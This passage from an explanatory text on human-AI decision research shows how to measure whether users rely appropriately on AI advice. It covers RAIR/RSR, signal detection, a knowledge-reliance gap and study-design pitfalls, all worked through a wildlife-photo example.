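Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Over all 40 photographs, her RAIR is 7/9 and her RSR is 3/7, so she accepts help readily but often gives up a correct answer when the AI is wrong. The most worrying figure is her RSR of 2/5 on the hidden animals. She had correctly identified five that the AI got wrong, but she switched to a wrong answer on three of them, even though she had named hidden animals as the AI's weak spot.

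Her RAIR on hidden animals is 1, but it is based on only one photograph. Failure regions typically provide few cases for measuring RAIR, because the AI is seldom right there when the user is wrong. At the rate in the example, a researcher would need about 100 photographs of hidden animals to collect ten such cases from one user. RSR has the same problem outside the region, where the AI makes few errors for the user to resist. Campagner and colleagues warn that conditional rates like these tend to have wide confidence intervals because they use only part of the data.

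When a question has more than two possible answers, some disagreements count toward neither RAIR nor RSR. On two of the 18 photographs where the user and the AI disagreed, both were wrong, and she switched to the AI's answer each time. Her accuracy didn't change, but she still accepted wrong advice. RAIR and RSR together cover only the other 16 disagreements.

They also score each decision by its outcome. A user who accepts the answer of an AI that is right nine times in ten will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, which lowers RSR even if accepting the answer was sensible. The right amount of reliance for a user depends on what she believed about the AI and about herself.

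### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers disagree about what these measures should capture. They divide 22 studies among three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take the "traditional" view and judge the final decision by whether the user accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view and use RAIR and RSR. The other two take the "dominance" view and measure whether the AI changed the user's mind and whether the change was for the better.

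The running example shows how much these views can differ. On the traditional view, 31 of her 40 decisions (78%) were appropriate. But in 21 of those, she and the AI had both identified the photograph correctly from the start, so she needed no advice. On the appropriateness view, which excludes these decisions, she did the right thing in 10 of 16 cases (63%). The dominance view counts the 13 times the AI changed her answer. Seven changes corrected a mistake, four introduced one, and two replaced one wrong answer with another.

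Thirteen of the studies report over-reliance, but the term can refer to different calculations. Raees and Papangelis describe it as accepting wrong advice. The example user's final answer matches the AI's on seven of the ten photographs the AI got wrong, so by that description her over-reliance is 70%. The formula in their appendix instead counts the right first answers that the user changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides that count by the number of times the user and the AI initially disagreed. For the same user, that gives 4/18, or 22%.

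The most common measure in the review was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 studies reported. Eight reported the agreement rate, eight the switch fraction, ten RAIR and nine RSR. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested 249 people on logical reasoning problems and, according to the review, reported all of these measures. Reporting them together is useful because readers can then see whether a high agreement rate reflects users switching to the AI's answer or first answers that already matched it, and whether the switches helped.

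Nearly all of these measures need a fixed right answer and a clear choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice. If a language model drafts a paragraph and the user keeps half of it and rewrites the rest, the user has neither accepted nor rejected it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly explored which measures to use for generative AI.

### Why better decisions need not mean better reliance

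The user gets 31 answers right, compared with 28 had she worked alone and 30 for the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term *complementarity* for decisions that are better with a human involved than the AI's alone, and hers meet that standard. On the hidden animals, though, the AI's advice reduced her right answers from seven to five. Her total doesn't show this loss because she improved from 21 to 26 on the others.

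Schoeffer and colleagues explain how the same amount of reliance can lead to different accuracy, using one-stage decisions with two possible answers. Suppose that the AI is right in 70% of cases and a user follows 70% of its advice. If she overrides exactly the 30% of recommendations that are wrong, she is right every time. If she overrides only correct recommendations, she is right 40% of the time.

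A user who can't tell right advice from wrong follows both equally often. If she follows a share *A* of the advice and the AI is right with probability *p*, her expected accuracy is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

With both at 70%, this is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. Whenever *p* is above one half, her accuracy rises with *A*. An explanation or a polished interface can therefore improve decisions by making people follow the AI more often, without helping them notice any of its errors.

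Schoeffer and colleagues consider only AI systems that do better than chance, but inside a failure region an AI can do worse. With *p* = 0.3, the formula becomes 0.7 − 0.4*A*, so accuracy falls as users follow the AI more often. (The figures would differ in the wildlife task, which has four possible answers.) An interface that increases reliance everywhere could raise overall accuracy while making decisions worse in the failure region, which users need to watch.

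The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows accuracy rising in this way. Its 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw the AI's advice before answering, and it was correct for 75% of the listings. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two thirds of their overrides were mistakes.

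Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, but the first share is larger only because right advice was three times as common. They overrode about 28% of the right advice (20.8 ÷ 75) and 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 ÷ 25), so they had some ability to spot errors, though they still followed most of the wrong advice.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which Schoeffer and colleagues mention as another approach to studying how people notice AI errors, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general readiness to accept it. It starts from two rates. *H* is the share of right advice that the user takes, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that she takes. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.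 Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A sensitivity of 0 means a user is as likely to take the AI's advice when it is wrong as when it is right. A bias of 0 means she leans toward neither taking nor rejecting the advice, and a negative bias means she leans toward taking it.

In her 18 disagreements with the AI, she switches to its answer in seven of the nine cases where it is right and six of the nine where it is wrong. The *z* values are 0.76 and 0.43, so her sensitivity is about 0.33 and her bias about −0.60. The low sensitivity means she can barely tell good advice from bad, and the negative bias means she usually takes the advice.

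The same calculation makes the used-car results easier to interpret. It uses the percentages for whole groups, so it is only approximate.

| Interface | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Separate assessments and explanations added | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

The richer interface mostly made participants rely more on the AI, while their ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changed. These values aren't directly comparable with the wildlife user's, because a one-stage study also includes cases where participants would have given the AI's answer without its advice.

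Signal detection measures assume that the user's impressions of right and wrong advice are normally distributed with the same spread. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. On the hidden animals, for example, she took right advice in one case out of one, and *z*(1) is infinite. A common repair adds half a case to the count and one to the total, but a single photograph still provides too little information to estimate her rate.

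Sensitivity's main limitation for a study of error knowledge is that it doesn't show how a user tells right advice from wrong. A user who switched in every disagreement about an animal in full view, but never when the animal was hidden, would have *H* = 8/9 and *F* = 3/9, which gives a sensitivity of 1.65. A zoologist who had never noticed that the AI is often wrong about hidden animals could score the same by recognising the species.

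### The region contrast

To see whether caution follows the failure region, a researcher can compare the two regions directly:

region contrast = switch fraction outside the failure region − switch fraction inside it.

For this user, the difference is 8/11 − 5/7, or about one percentage point. She answered every quiz question about the region correctly, but she gives way to the AI almost as often inside the region as outside it.

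Switching should be measured both inside and outside the region, because a warning can make people more careful everywhere, not just inside the region, where caution is needed. Suppose one researcher tells the user only that the AI makes mistakes, and another tells her that it makes them on hidden animals. The table shows what might happen.

| Situation | Switches, partly hidden | Switches, full view | Region contrast |
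|---|---|---|---|
| No further warning | 5/7 (71%) | 8/11 (73%) | 1 point |
| General caution | 2/7 (29%) | 3/11 (27%) | −1 point |
| Targeted caution | 2/7 (29%) | 8/11 (73%) | 44 points |

Both warnings cut switching on hidden animals to 29%, but after the general warning the user also keeps her own answer in most of the 11 disagreements over animals in full view, although the AI is right in eight of them. A researcher who looked only at the hidden animals would conclude that the warnings worked equally well. The contrast shows the difference because it is one region's switching fraction minus the other's, so a fall of the same size in both cancels out. For the same reason, the contrast doesn't depend on whether a person likes taking advice in general.

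A large contrast still doesn't prove that someone is using error knowledge. The AI is wrong in six of the seven disagreements inside the region and in only three of the 11 outside it. A user who has never noticed the region may still often see when an answer is implausible. If she switches in 80% of disagreements when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong, she will switch in about 46% of the disagreements over hidden animals and 69% of the others. Her contrast will be 23 points, all of it from judging the answers themselves.

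A researcher can check for this by comparing only the disagreements in which the AI is wrong. In the running example, the user switches in four of six such cases inside the region and two of three outside it. Both rates are 67%, so her contrast on this stricter comparison is zero.

People can also vary their reliance between kinds of case for a bad reason. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw separate assessments that the AI had made from the photographs and from the technical specifications. The AI's overall advice was right on 75% of listings whether or not these assessments agreed, but participants treated agreement as reassuring. When the assessments agreed, displaying them raised the share of advice that participants followed from about 69% to 79%. When they disagreed, the share stayed at about 65%. The display therefore widened the difference in reliance between the two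 kinds of listing from about four points to 13. Such a difference needs to be read alongside a test of what the user believes.

A user's contrast can also be close to zero even though she is using what she knows. If hidden animals are harder for her, she may be less sure of her own answers there and switch more often, which can cancel the effect of her caution about the AI.

One person's contrast over 40 photographs is also too noisy to show whether she is ignoring what she knows, because it rests on so few disagreements. If her switches were independent, the standard error of her one-point contrast would be about 22 points, so her true contrast could plausibly be 40 points in either direction. Averaging over 100 similar users would reduce the error from chance to about two points, though real differences between users would add to the total error.

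## Working out how much reliance a user's own beliefs justify

The user in the wildlife-camera example knows that the AI gets only about 30% of partly hidden animals right, yet she switches to its answer in five of the seven disagreements over them. Her switching contradicts what she knows only if she thinks she would do better than the AI on her own. A quiz about the AI can't show whether she thinks so, because it has no questions about her own accuracy.

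The researcher therefore also has to ask about the user's own accuracy, with a question such as "Of 100 photographs with a partly hidden animal, how many would you get right on your own?" People seem to weigh their own accuracy against the AI's. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) studied over 1,100 crowdworkers and found that their beliefs about how people and AI compare on a task affected whether they heeded the AI's advice.

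### When switching is the better bet

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy in a region, as the user believes it to be, and *u* her own accuracy there, again as she believes it to be. Let *b* be the chance that both of them are right about the same photograph. Then

chance that only the AI is right = *a* − *b*

chance that only the user is right = *u* − *b*

difference = (*a* − *b*) − (*u* − *b*) = *a* − *u*.

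When the user and the AI are both right they agree, and when only one is right they disagree. So when they disagree, the AI's answer is more likely to be right than hers if *a* is greater than *u*, and she should switch to it. If *a* is smaller than *u*, her answer is more likely to be right, and she should keep it.

Because *b* cancels out, the researcher doesn't need to know whether the user and the AI tend to fail on the same photographs. The table shows this for 100 hidden animals, with the AI right on 30 and the user on 70.

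| Overlap | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the user right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets every photograph that the AI gets | 30 | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Their errors are unrelated | 21 | 9 | 49 | −40 |
| They are never right about the same photograph | 0 | 30 | 70 | −40 |

The overlap affects how often they disagree, and so how much a single disagreement is worth, but not which answer she should prefer.

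The rule assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that she chooses between her own answer and the AI's. If mistaking a protected species for a common one were much worse than the reverse, she would have to compare the expected value of each answer instead of its chance of being right.

### The gap as a number

Suppose a user says that the AI is right on 30% of hidden animals and 90% of the others, and that on her own she is right on 70% of each kind. The rule uses these beliefs to give her belief-implied reliance. Subtracting that from her observed switch fraction gives the knowledge-reliance gap.

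| | Partly hidden | Full view |
|---|---|---|
| Believed accuracy of the AI (*a*) | 30% | 90% |
| Believed accuracy of the user (*u*) | 70% | 70% |
| *a* − *u* | −40 points | +20 points |
| Switches her beliefs imply | 0 of 7 | 11 of 11 |
| Switches she makes | 5 of 7 | 8 of 11 |
| Knowledge-reliance gap | +71 points | −27 points |

Her own beliefs about how accurate she and the AI are imply that she relies on it far too much when the animal is hidden and somewhat too little when it is in full view. If she had acted on those beliefs, she would have kept her seven right answers on the hidden animals and matched the AI's 27 on the visible ones, for a total of 34 right answers instead of 31.

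The gap should be reported by region because opposite errors cancel out in the total. Over all 40 photographs, she switches in 13 of her 18 decisions and her beliefs imply 11 switches, so the gap is only 11 percentage points. But eight of the 18 decisions go against her beliefs. In five she switches when her beliefs imply keeping her own answer, and in three she keeps her answer when they imply switching.

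A user with a gap of zero can still decide badly, like the translator who wrongly distrusts long sentences. Someone who believes the AI gets 80% of the hidden animals right and switches to its answer in all seven disagreements has no gap, but she loses five right answers and gains one.

### Why beliefs about a region are not enough

The table uses the same figures for every hidden animal, but the user may be certain of one and guessing at the next. With four species to choose from, a pure guess has a 25% chance of being right, which is lower than the 30% chance she gives the AI.

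Suppose she had rated her chance of being right after each first answer, and had put it at 25% for two of the five hidden animals where she switched. Those two switches would be consistent with her beliefs, which now imply two switches out of seven instead of none, so the gap falls from 5/7 to 3/7, or from 71 to 43 points. Her overall estimate of 70% could still be honest if her ratings for the other eight hidden animals averaged about 81%. Outside the region, if she was 95% sure of her answer for each of the three animals in full view where she kept it when the AI disagreed, then keeping it was consistent with her beliefs and the gap there disappears.

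A researcher who recorded only the user's beliefs about each region would have counted all of these cases as failures to act on what she knew. This error is probably common, because people tend to defer when they are unsure. Researchers measuring the gap should therefore ask users how confident they are in their own answer on every case.

Ideally, the user would also estimate the AI's chance of being right on every case, because a photograph that is nearly impossible for her may also be harder than usual for the AI. If she thinks the AI's chance on those two photographs is 15% rather than 30%, switching was a mistake given her own beliefs after all.

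The timing of her ratings also matters, because ratings she gives after her final decision may partly reflect that decision. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that greater reliance on the AI's advice was associated with greater confidence afterwards, both in the AI and in oneself. Ratings given before the advice avoid this problem, but they leave out what she learns from the answer itself. For example, when the AI says "otter", she may look again and notice webbed feet. Reasons of this kind could explain some of the three switches that still look inconsistent, so the remaining gap is better read as an upper estimate of her mistakes.

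### When the effort isn't worth it

So far, the user's own answer has cost her nothing. In ordinary work it takes time, and accepting the AI's answer saves that time. If a right answer is worth *v* to her and working one out costs her *c*, doing the work pays only if

(*u* − *a*) × *v* > *c*.

For a hidden animal, *u* − *a* is 0.4. If the study pays 10 cents for a right answer, a user's own answer is worth 4 cents more on average than the AI's. A user who would rather give up 5 cents than study a blurred photograph for a minute should therefore accept the AI's answer, even though she believes it is probably wrong. Taking her effort into account lowers the accuracy the AI must exceed from *u* to *u* − *c*/*v*, which here is 0.7 − 0.5, or 20%.

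This explanation can apply in a one-stage or delegation study, where accepting the advice lets her skip the work. It mostly doesn't apply in a two-stage decision, because she has already studied the photograph by the time she sees the AI's answer, and keeping her own answer takes no more effort than changing it. The 5 cents are spent either way, so only *a* and *u* should affect her choice.

Effort can still affect the results, because a user who knows that the AI's answer is coming may give a careless first answer, which makes switching sensible on that photograph. Confidence ratings on each case would reveal this if she is candid, and so would first answers that are much less accurate than those of people who work without the AI. The two-stage design also removes a reason for reliance that may be important outside the laboratory, so a small gap under this design doesn't show that the same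 people would override the AI when they are busy.

### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

The switching rule is all or nothing. If the user put the AI's accuracy at 48% and her own at 50%, her beliefs would still imply no switches, and five switches out of seven would still produce a gap of 71 points. But she would expect five switches at random among those seven disagreements to lose her only about 0.14 of a right answer, compared with 2.9 when her beliefs are 30% and 70%.

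*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by measuring reliance in terms of the loss it causes. It separates what a person loses by relying on the AI too often or too rarely from what she loses by relying on it in the wrong cases. Its measure of reliance is the switch fraction. The calculation below assumes that each right answer in the running example is worth one point and that the photographs differ only in region.

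1. Find the *rational baseline*, *R*∅, which is the better of two blanket policies, always using one's own answer or always using the AI's. They score 28 and 30, so *R*∅ = 30.
2. Find the *rational benchmark*, *R*, which is the best score for someone who chooses between the two answers case by case and knows how likely each is to be right. She would keep her own answers on hidden animals and take the AI's on the rest, so *R* = 7 + 27 = 34.
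3. Subtract to get Δ = *R* − *R*∅ = 4, the most that combining the two can add.
4. Record the actual score, *B* = 31.
5. Find *R*ᵐ, the best score for someone who has to switch as often as the user did but can choose where. With 13 switches to place, she would use 11 on the animals in full view and the other two on hidden animals. Each of those two costs 4/7 of a point on average, because the AI alone is right in one of the seven disagreements and the user alone in five. So *R*ᵐ = 34 − 8/7, or about 32.9.

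The two losses are then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) ÷ Δ = 1.1 ÷ 4 = 0.29

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) ÷ Δ = 1.9 ÷ 4 = 0.46.

Together they come to 0.75, because she missed three of the four available points. Well over half of the loss comes from which photographs she switched on rather than how often she switched. Persuading her to switch 11 times instead of 13 would recover little unless she also chose different photographs.

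Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve results further. Bansal, Wu and colleagues suggested that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI, since they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The reanalysis found that people switched to the AI's answer more often than was best, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor choices about which questions to accept the AI's answer on. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations might do more good by helping people see where the AI is likely to fail than by adjusting their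 general level of trust.

The result depends on what the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. If a researcher treats every photograph as unique, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the outcome of each. In the running example, she would then score 37, missing only the three photographs that both the user and the AI got wrong. The user's discrimination loss would rise from 0.46 to 0.57. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of estimate as an upper bound on the benchmark. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and check the estimate on held-out data. Their finding about the law-school questions held under both methods.

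The main limitation for a study of error knowledge is that the benchmark uses the true chances of being right, not the user's beliefs, so discrimination loss doesn't show whether she knew about the failure region. Guo and colleagues note that this loss can come from misjudging either the AI's chances or one's own. A researcher who has recorded the user's beliefs can run the same five steps with her stated probabilities in place of the true ones. The losses then measure what she gave up by her own estimates.

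### What participants need to be told

Suppose a user expects to get 70% right herself, and a researcher tells her only that the AI is right 75% of the time. Given only this, her best policy is to switch to the AI's answer in all 18 disagreements, including the seven over hidden animals. If she does so and the researcher reports that she over-relied in the failure region, he is blaming her for not using information that nobody gave her.

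Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, turn this into a general condition. An experimenter can call a decision biased or flawed only if the participants had enough information for a perfectly rational agent to work out the best choice. Participants must know their options, what might turn out to be true, and how their choices will be scored. They also need some basis for judging how likely each outcome is, given what they see. Their decisions should be judged against the best choice given that information, not against what happened to be true. A person who carries an umbrella because the forecast gave a high chance of rain has not made a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

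They checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 and found 39 to which the condition applied. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance. Only ten (26%) had given participants enough information, seven in every experimental condition and three in only some. Another 25 had not, and four did not report enough detail to tell. Newer studies may do better, but much of what researchers believe about over-reliance comes from that period.

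A common fault was to tell participants how accurate the AI had been on test data and then show them a set of cases on which its accuracy was different. Only seven of the 39 studies consistently scored decisions by the same rule that determined participants' pay, and 14 paid a flat amount. A participant on flat pay may reasonably care more about finishing quickly than about being right.

The knowledge-reliance gap is less demanding in one respect, because it compares a user's decisions with her own beliefs, which needn't be true or come from the researcher. But the user has to know what counts as a good result. If she thinks the study rewards agreement with the AI, or that missing an animal is worse than naming the wrong one, her decisions may fit her beliefs and the researcher will still compute a gap.

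Hullman and colleagues also list four sources of lost performance. People may start with wrong expectations, misread what they are shown, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or fail to choose the best action given that conclusion. The knowledge-reliance gap corresponds most closely to the last of these, which they call optimization loss. The term also covers lapses of attention and cases where the number a person reports isn't quite the one she had in mind.

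### How often people act on beliefs they have stated

Experimental economists have studied this last kind of failure for decades, using games instead of AI advice. In a typical game, two players each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and a nine-cell table shows what each will earn. A player also states how likely she thinks each of her opponent's actions is. The researcher can use these beliefs to work out which action has the highest expected payoff for her. Economists call this action her *best response*, and it corresponds to belief-implied reliance.

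In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 normal-form games and stated their beliefs about what their opponents would do. On average, players failed to choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. A statistical analysis that allowed for random errors in choosing also rejected the hypothesis that the choices and the stated beliefs came from the same underlying beliefs. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the choices did. An earlier version of the paper suggests this was because players seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they played. A user who thinks carefully about the AI's weak spots during a quiz but hardly at all during the task would show the same pattern.

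Other economists have replied that the result depends partly on how the experiment presents the problem. In Rey-Biel (2005), *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, 80 students chose the best response to their own stated beliefs 73% of the time. The two players' earnings always added up to the same amount, the payoffs were small round numbers, and he asked how many of ten opponents would choose each action instead of asking for probabilities. He suggests that any of these changes could explain the higher figure. But the rate was only 48% and 55% in the two games where players could not simplify the problem by ruling out clearly worse actions.

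In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) tried to remove two obstacles that might stop people from acting on their beliefs: forgetting them and finding the arithmetic too hard. Their 100 participants first ranked all the possible payoffs in each of eight games and estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each action. Both answers stayed on the screen while participants made their own choice. Only 54% of choices were best responses to their stated beliefs, or 57% after allowing for participants who cared about the other player's earnings. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants could also see the rules they had written, and the effect was similarly modest. Alempaki and colleagues asked for frequencies, as Rey-Biel had, so that wording can't be enough to produce consistent choices.

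They did find that people missed the best response less often when missing it lowered their expected payoff more. Many of the inconsistent choices were between actions with nearly equal expected payoffs, where a small error can change the decision. A count of inconsistent decisions therefore overstates how much people lose by them. A knowledge-reliance gap also overstates the loss in a region where *a* and *u* are close.

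Another reply is that people may not have one fixed belief to act on. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, propose that a person who is unsure has a range of beliefs and draws one from it each time she needs it, so she may state one belief and act on another. When they asked participants for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, with no new information, the answers often differed.

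For the wildlife task, suppose the user's belief about the AI is spread evenly between 10% and 50% for a hidden animal. She will say about 30% on average. If she gives herself 40% on a photograph, one draw in four will be above 40% and she will switch, although her average belief implies that she never should. If she gives herself 70%, no draw is high enough, so this kind of uncertainty can't explain a switch.

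More information doesn't always make people's choices fit their beliefs better. In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 people chose among four boxes, trying to avoid the one an earlier participant had picked. They first saw between zero and 360 of the earlier choices. About 68% of their own choices fitted their stated beliefs, and this share didn't rise with the amount of information. Wolff and Folli's explanation is that evidence against what a person already thinks can leave her less certain. A briefing on the failure region might do this to a user who had assumed that the AI handles hidden animals well.

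There is some evidence that people also don't reliably make the comparison needed to decide whether to switch when they have AI advice, although comparing two numbers looks easier than playing these games. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people with AI assistance estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and then made a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule connected participants' probabilities with their predictions. Advice may also influence people regardless of how good they believe it to be, as Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) found for guesses in a paid task in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*.

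Researchers can compare a gap with these results if the number of options is the same. Someone who picks at random among three actions chooses the best response a third of the time, but someone who keeps or switches her answer at random follows her beliefs half the time. In the earlier work that Wolff and Folli list, rates for games with two actions per player range from 57% to 89%. The wildlife user acted on her regional beliefs in ten of 18 disagreements, or 56%, which is just below that range and only slightly better than chance. If the two hidden animals on which she was guessing are counted as consistent with her beliefs, the rate rises to 12 of 18, or 67%.

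## Arranging the study so that one measure does not distort the other

To compute a knowledge-reliance gap, a researcher has to test a user's beliefs and record the user's decisions, and taking one measure can change the other. In the wildlife-camera example, a quiz about partly hidden animals may make the user more careful with them during the task, and the task may teach her things she didn't know when she took the quiz. Other design choices, such as how often the AI fails and how participants earn money, can also create or hide a gap.

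### Quiz before or after the task

A quiz before the task reminds the user of the failure region just before she needs it. She would then usually switch less often on hidden animals, so the study would find a smaller gap than she would show at work, where nobody quizzes her first. This is an example of *reactivity*, a change in behaviour caused by measuring it.

A quiz after the task measures what a participant knows by then. Suppose she first notices at the thirtieth photograph that the AI does badly on hidden animals. She will name them correctly in the quiz, and the researcher will count her earlier switches to the AI's answer as failures to use knowledge she didn't yet have, which will make the gap look too large. Receiving advice can also change beliefs by itself. An experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* found that it raised people's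 confidence in the AI and in themselves.

Researchers often put questionnaires last to avoid influencing the task. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, participants rated how mentally demanding the tasks were only after finishing all of them. That order works for rating the task itself, but a questionnaire given at the end can't measure what a user knew about the AI's errors before she started.

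A *four-group design*, or Solomon four-group design, measures the reactivity directly. The researcher randomly decides whether to tell each participant about the failure region and, separately, whether to quiz her before the task. The table shows invented switch fractions on hidden animals.

| | No quiz first | Quiz first | Effect of the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told | 75% | 70% | −5 points |
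| Told | 71% | 50% | −21 points |
| Effect of telling | −4 points | −20 points | −16 points |

Telling people about the region lowers switching by 4 points without a quiz and by 20 points with one. A researcher who quizzed everyone would therefore report a 20-point drop, although an employer who warned its staff without quizzing them could expect a drop of only 4 points.

An ordinary control group doesn't solve this problem. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* explains that behavioural scientists introduced control groups about a century ago partly because testing people beforehand affected them. If both groups take the same test, its effect should cancel out in the comparison, provided it is the same size in both groups. Here the quiz lowers switching by 5 points in one group and 21 in the other.

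Taking the quiz first also makes the measured gap smaller. If the told participants' quiz answers imply that they should never switch on hidden animals, those who took the quiz first have a gap of 50 points. The others probably held similar beliefs before the task, since the quiz was assigned at random, so their gap is about 71 points.

The design needs many participants because, with the same total number of people, the standard error of the 16-point figure is twice that of a simple comparison between two groups. A cheaper alternative is to brief and quiz an extra group who do not do the task. Researchers can then compare this group's average beliefs with the decisions of people who had the same briefing but no quiz, although this does not measure the gap for any individual.

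### How much asking questions changes behaviour

Health researchers have studied reactivity most closely. They call it the *question-behaviour effect* when answering questions about a behaviour changes that behaviour. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with over 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06. If half of people would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 raises the share to about 60%, and 0.06 raises it to about 52%.

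Even the smaller figure may be too high. In the six trials with a preregistered protocol, Miles and colleagues found an effect of −0.02 (indistinguishable from zero), compared with 0.09 in the other 37. They also found signs of publication bias.

A quiz on an AI's weak spots could have a larger effect than a health questionnaire, though, because the decisions follow within minutes and the quiz covers the same material as the warning. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a set of expert recommendations, lists a short follow-up and a measurement that resembles the intervention among the signs of a higher risk of bias. Specific questions might also have more effect than general ones, but *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* notes that researchers have yet to explore this. Even a small effect can matter when the benefit under study is itself small,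 as *In randomization we trust?* points out about trials of brief alcohol interventions. In the invented data, a warning alone lowers switching by 4 points.

Economists have tested whether stating beliefs changes how people play games, with mixed results. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects. Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, found an effect in a repeated game, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose possible payoffs were very unequal. The effect appeared when players stated their beliefs under a scoring rule, but not when they answered simpler, unpaid questions. In games where players contribute to a shared fund, Croson (2000) found that asking for beliefs lowered contributions, Gächter and Renner (2010) found that it raised them, and Wilcox and Feltovich (2000) found no difference.

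None of these experiments tested a quiz about an AI's errors, so researchers don't know how much reactivity to subtract. Rutström and Wilcox's finding suggests comparing early trials with late ones, since the effect of a quiz may wear off.

A quiz can also make telling participants about the region look less effective than it is. If "partly hidden animals" is one of the answer options, participants who weren't told get a hint. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* describes a similar problem in trials that measure walking with pedometers. Wearing a pedometer encourages people to track their steps, so the control group receives part of the treatment and the difference between the groups shrinks. Open questions reveal less, as does a list with several plausible weak spots.

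### Asking for a first answer

Measuring the switch fraction requires the user to give a first answer before she sees the AI's advice. This may make her rely less on the AI, because she has already thought about the photograph and committed to an answer. A two-stage study can therefore understate over-reliance inside the failure region and overstate under-reliance outside it.

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) as evidence that assessing a problem independently reduces over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on *cognitive forcing*, which means withholding information or making users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. In one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably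 than explanations did. But three such methods failed in another study the review mentions, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The effect seems to depend on the task and the people.

The order of information matters for opinions too. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came first. People who had already read other users' reviews often didn't revise their opinion after seeing the AI's summary. Reliance may also differ between a relaxed laboratory study and real work, since the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests that time pressure increases the influence of AI advice.

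Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did not ask for first answers, because they consider them somewhat artificial. Their 132 participants identified objects in 256 distorted images. The AI's answer was visible from the start for 48 images, then absent for the next 16, and this pattern repeated four times. The images without AI advice showed how well people did alone. Participants came close to the best accuracy possible from combining their own answers with the AI's. However, they also rated their confidence in every answer, and the researchers suggest that this made them think harder. Confidence ratings may have some of the same effect as a first answer.

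Computing the gap requires both, so the remedy is to randomly assign some participants to a one-stage version without either and compare agreement rates. If one-stage users match the AI on 80% of hidden animals and two-stage users on 70%, the two-stage procedure has lowered agreement by about ten points. Few researchers have made this comparison. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a two-stage procedure and four showed the advice from the start, so as few as two may have used both designs.

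### The mix of trials

Failures have to be common enough to measure, but making them more common lowers the AI's overall accuracy. In the running example, a quarter of the photographs show hidden animals and the AI gets 75% of all photographs right. If half did, it would get only 60% right, below the user's own 70%. A user who knew only these overall figures would do best to keep all her own answers. Her caution about hidden animals would then look like error knowledge, even if she had never noticed that the AI does worse on them.

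Anthis and colleagues found that people rely less on an AI when they have seen it fail more often. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool make one, three or five errors while attempting ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

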